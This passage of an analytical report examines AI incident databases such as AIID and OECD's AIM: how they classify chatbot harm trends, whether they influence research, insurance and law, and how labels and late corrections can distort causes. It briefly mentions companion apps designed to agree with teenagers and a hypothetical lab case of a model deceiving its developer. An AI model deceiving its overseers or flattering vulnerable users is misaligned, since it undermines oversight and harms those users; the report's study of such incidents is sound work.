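Their final classification, made with medium confidence, is "Mitigating", which means exposure is growing while the harm rate falls. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "Unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "Escalating", in which exposure and the harm rate both rise, 9.8 percent.

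The word "Mitigating" could easily reassure people too much, since the estimated number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues warn readers to always check the underlying estimates too. The table covers bad responses, not injuries, so it does not show whether more people hurt themselves.

The result depends heavily on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so exposure largely cancels out of the harm rate. That leaves the share of bad responses, which they took from OpenAI's assessment and applied to every other chatbot. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, some of whom used companion apps designed to agree with them. If those apps did not improve as ChatGPT did, the average could hide a worsening problem.

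The databases hardly affected the classification. They supplied details of individual cases and a minimum for the harm estimate, but that minimum was too low to matter. Three further examples were harder to classify. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams at all, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only with a weak measure of exposure, because attackers do not disclose how many people they have targeted.

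### Evidence that databases influence priorities

The OECD launched AIM partly to support policy and regulatory decisions, but that purpose does not show that AIM has influenced them. A database has directly influenced a piece of work if the work would have been different without the database's entries. A citation is weaker evidence of influence, because the writer may have reached the conclusion before consulting the database. A resemblance between a law and a database may be a coincidence.

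The databases' clearest direct influence is on research. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) bases its taxonomy of privacy and ethical incidents on 202 AIAAIC cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorts 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC into 41 harms and 14 kinds of failure. It finds that most incidents arose from how people used the technology and that most victims were not the users. It therefore recommends prioritizing remedies such as disclosure and public education.

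That recommendation reflects the gaps in the databases. Deepfakes of celebrities get into the news easily, while a gradual loss of creative work or critical thinking doesn't happen on a particular date. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their incidents probably don't represent all harm from generative AI, and that slow-building harms are unlikely to appear. Their finding is good evidence of what gets reported, but it is weaker evidence for deciding what to fix first.

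The OECD report *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks which ones attract more or less coverage. AIM directly influenced the report, but the OECD also owns the database, and the abstract mentions no decision that the report changed. McGregor presented AIID at a workshop on incident management held by the US standards agency NIST in May 2026. The presentation shows government interest, but it is no stronger evidence of influence than a citation.

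Writing about insurance, Trout and colleagues used AIID to argue that frontier AI is becoming more reliable per use. But they think public databases are too biased and not detailed enough for setting prices, and they want insurers to pool their own claims data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating insurance risks among the uses of incident reports, but doesn't show that AIID or AIM has changed any premiums.

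The EU AI Act probably influenced the OECD's definition of "AI incident", which AIM uses, rather than the other way round. The Act's definition of "serious incident" and the OECD's definition list the same four kinds of harm in the same order: harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property or the environment. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the OECD published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). An older OECD definition, which Agarwal and Nene quote, had a different structure.

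| Possible influence | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Research taxonomies | Li and colleagues and others built them from AIID and AIAAIC entries | Direct influence |
| OECD report on trends | AIM supplied the data | Direct influence on the report, none shown on policy |
| Insurance | Trout and colleagues used AIID in an index | Direct influence on an argument, none shown on prices |
| US government | McGregor spoke at a NIST workshop | No more than a citation |
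| EU definition of a serious incident | It resembles the OECD's, which came later | Coincidence, or influence in the other direction |

Practitioners seem to want better data. In a survey by Mengesha and colleagues, 95 percent of 44 respondents said they would use sound estimates of which AI harms were growing. But many of the 44 had already taken part in the project's interviews, and the survey measured intended use, not actual use. McGregor, who runs AIID, co-wrote both the Mengesha and Trout papers, so part of the case for the database's usefulness comes from the person who runs it.

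### The aviation precedent

Supporters of incident databases often point to aviation. The AI Incident Database notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its failures. Better aircraft must also account for some of the decline, but investigators' findings helped engineers build them.

Trout and colleagues give two precedents that depended less on formal accident investigations and show that collecting incidents can change what professionals do. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports while protecting the identity of those who send them. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project gathered malpractice claims involving anaesthesia and turned them into advice on safer practice, which helped to sharply reduce deaths.

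They also had information that AI databases mostly lack. A pilot can describe an alarm that nobody heard, and a claims file contains medical records. An AIID editor usually has a news story whose writer never saw the system's logs. Aviation also has a good measure of exposure, so safety officials can tell whether deaths fell because flying got safer or because fewer people flew.

The precedent is therefore a good argument for confidential reporting from inside AI companies, but a weaker one for expecting the same benefits from news archives. Some companies share information about security flaws with one another. McGregor thinks this is commercially simpler than sharing information about accidents, because a list of accidents can help someone sue the product's maker.

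### Priorities for harms with few records

Lawmakers can regulate a risk without a long list of past cases, as California's SB 53 shows. The law mainly addresses catastrophes, of which the databases contain few if any examples. By contrast, the largest categories in the AI Incident Database under the MIT domain taxonomy were malicious use (283 incidents), system failures (261) and discrimination or toxic content (219), according to labels that software assigned.

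AIID's rules make this mismatch almost inevitable. They normally exclude forecasts, thought experiments and failures confined to tests, which are the main evidence about disasters that have not happened yet. If a model deceives its developer in a lab experiment, lawmakers may reasonably worry, but AIID would classify it as an issue at most.

Ignoring such evidence could be a serious mistake. Suppose one kind of accident kills 50 people a year, one at a time, and another has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 10,000. The second has the higher expected toll, 100 deaths a year, yet there is a 90 percent chance that no database will contain an example after ten years. But someone has to estimate that 1 percent, and if the true chance were 0.1 percent, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year and the first kind of accident would take priority.

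People therefore also set priorities through experiments, argument and expert opinion. In 2026, for example, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts which AI risks mattered most. Databases are more useful for harms that are frequent, visible and roughly countable. A single well-documented case in a database can also show that something is possible.

### When a disputed cause becomes a label

A database field usually holds a word or two, so it has much less room than a news article to describe a disagreement about causes. An early version of the labels by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, included a field called "Party responsible for AI system", under which the AI Incident Database listed 19 incidents for Google. "Responsible" here means having operational control of the system, but someone who sees only the field's name and the number could easily think that Google was to blame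 for 19 incidents.

Coding rules can hide uncertainty too. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether that was the wrong decision, but the researchers coded it as wrong. They explain this rule in their methods, but readers cannot tell from the final percentages which cases it affected.

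Timing is a particular problem for AIM. It adds articles to an event for up to four days, and a language model writes the summary and labels from three of them when the event enters the database. If AIM had covered the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, it might well have recorded the cause as a typing error, which was the popular explanation at the time. The regulators' report came out almost five months after the crash.

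The OECD acknowledges that articles published after the four days are likely to be recorded as a separate event, although it uses another language model to try to merge similar entries. A correction might therefore appear as a second incident while the first entry stays unchanged. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' claims.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has better procedures for correcting its entries. Its fields refer to the "alleged" developer and deployer, and editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" while the facts are in dispute. If later reporting undermines an entry, editors are supposed to revise it to show the uncertainty, and to reclassify or remove it if nothing still supports the claim that AI was involved. They are also supposed to leave a note when they change what an incident covers. According to the database, two people independently assign the newer CSET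 labels, and readers can report mistakes in them.

Editors may drop "allegedly" once a court or regulator has formally found a violation, provided they state only the finding. This is sensible, but it can make a wider dispute look settled. For example, a court found that Navinder Sarao's trading contributed to an imbalance in the order book on the day of the 2010 crash. An entry could report this accurately, and many readers would still conclude that the court had found that he caused the crash.

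Corrections don't automatically reach people who have already used the data. Researchers can download copies of AIID, and a copy from May keeps its old labels even if an editor fixes them in June. Editors sometimes merge two names for the same company, which changes its number of incidents even though no new incident has occurred. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of their copy and to read the reports behind an entry before relying on its label.
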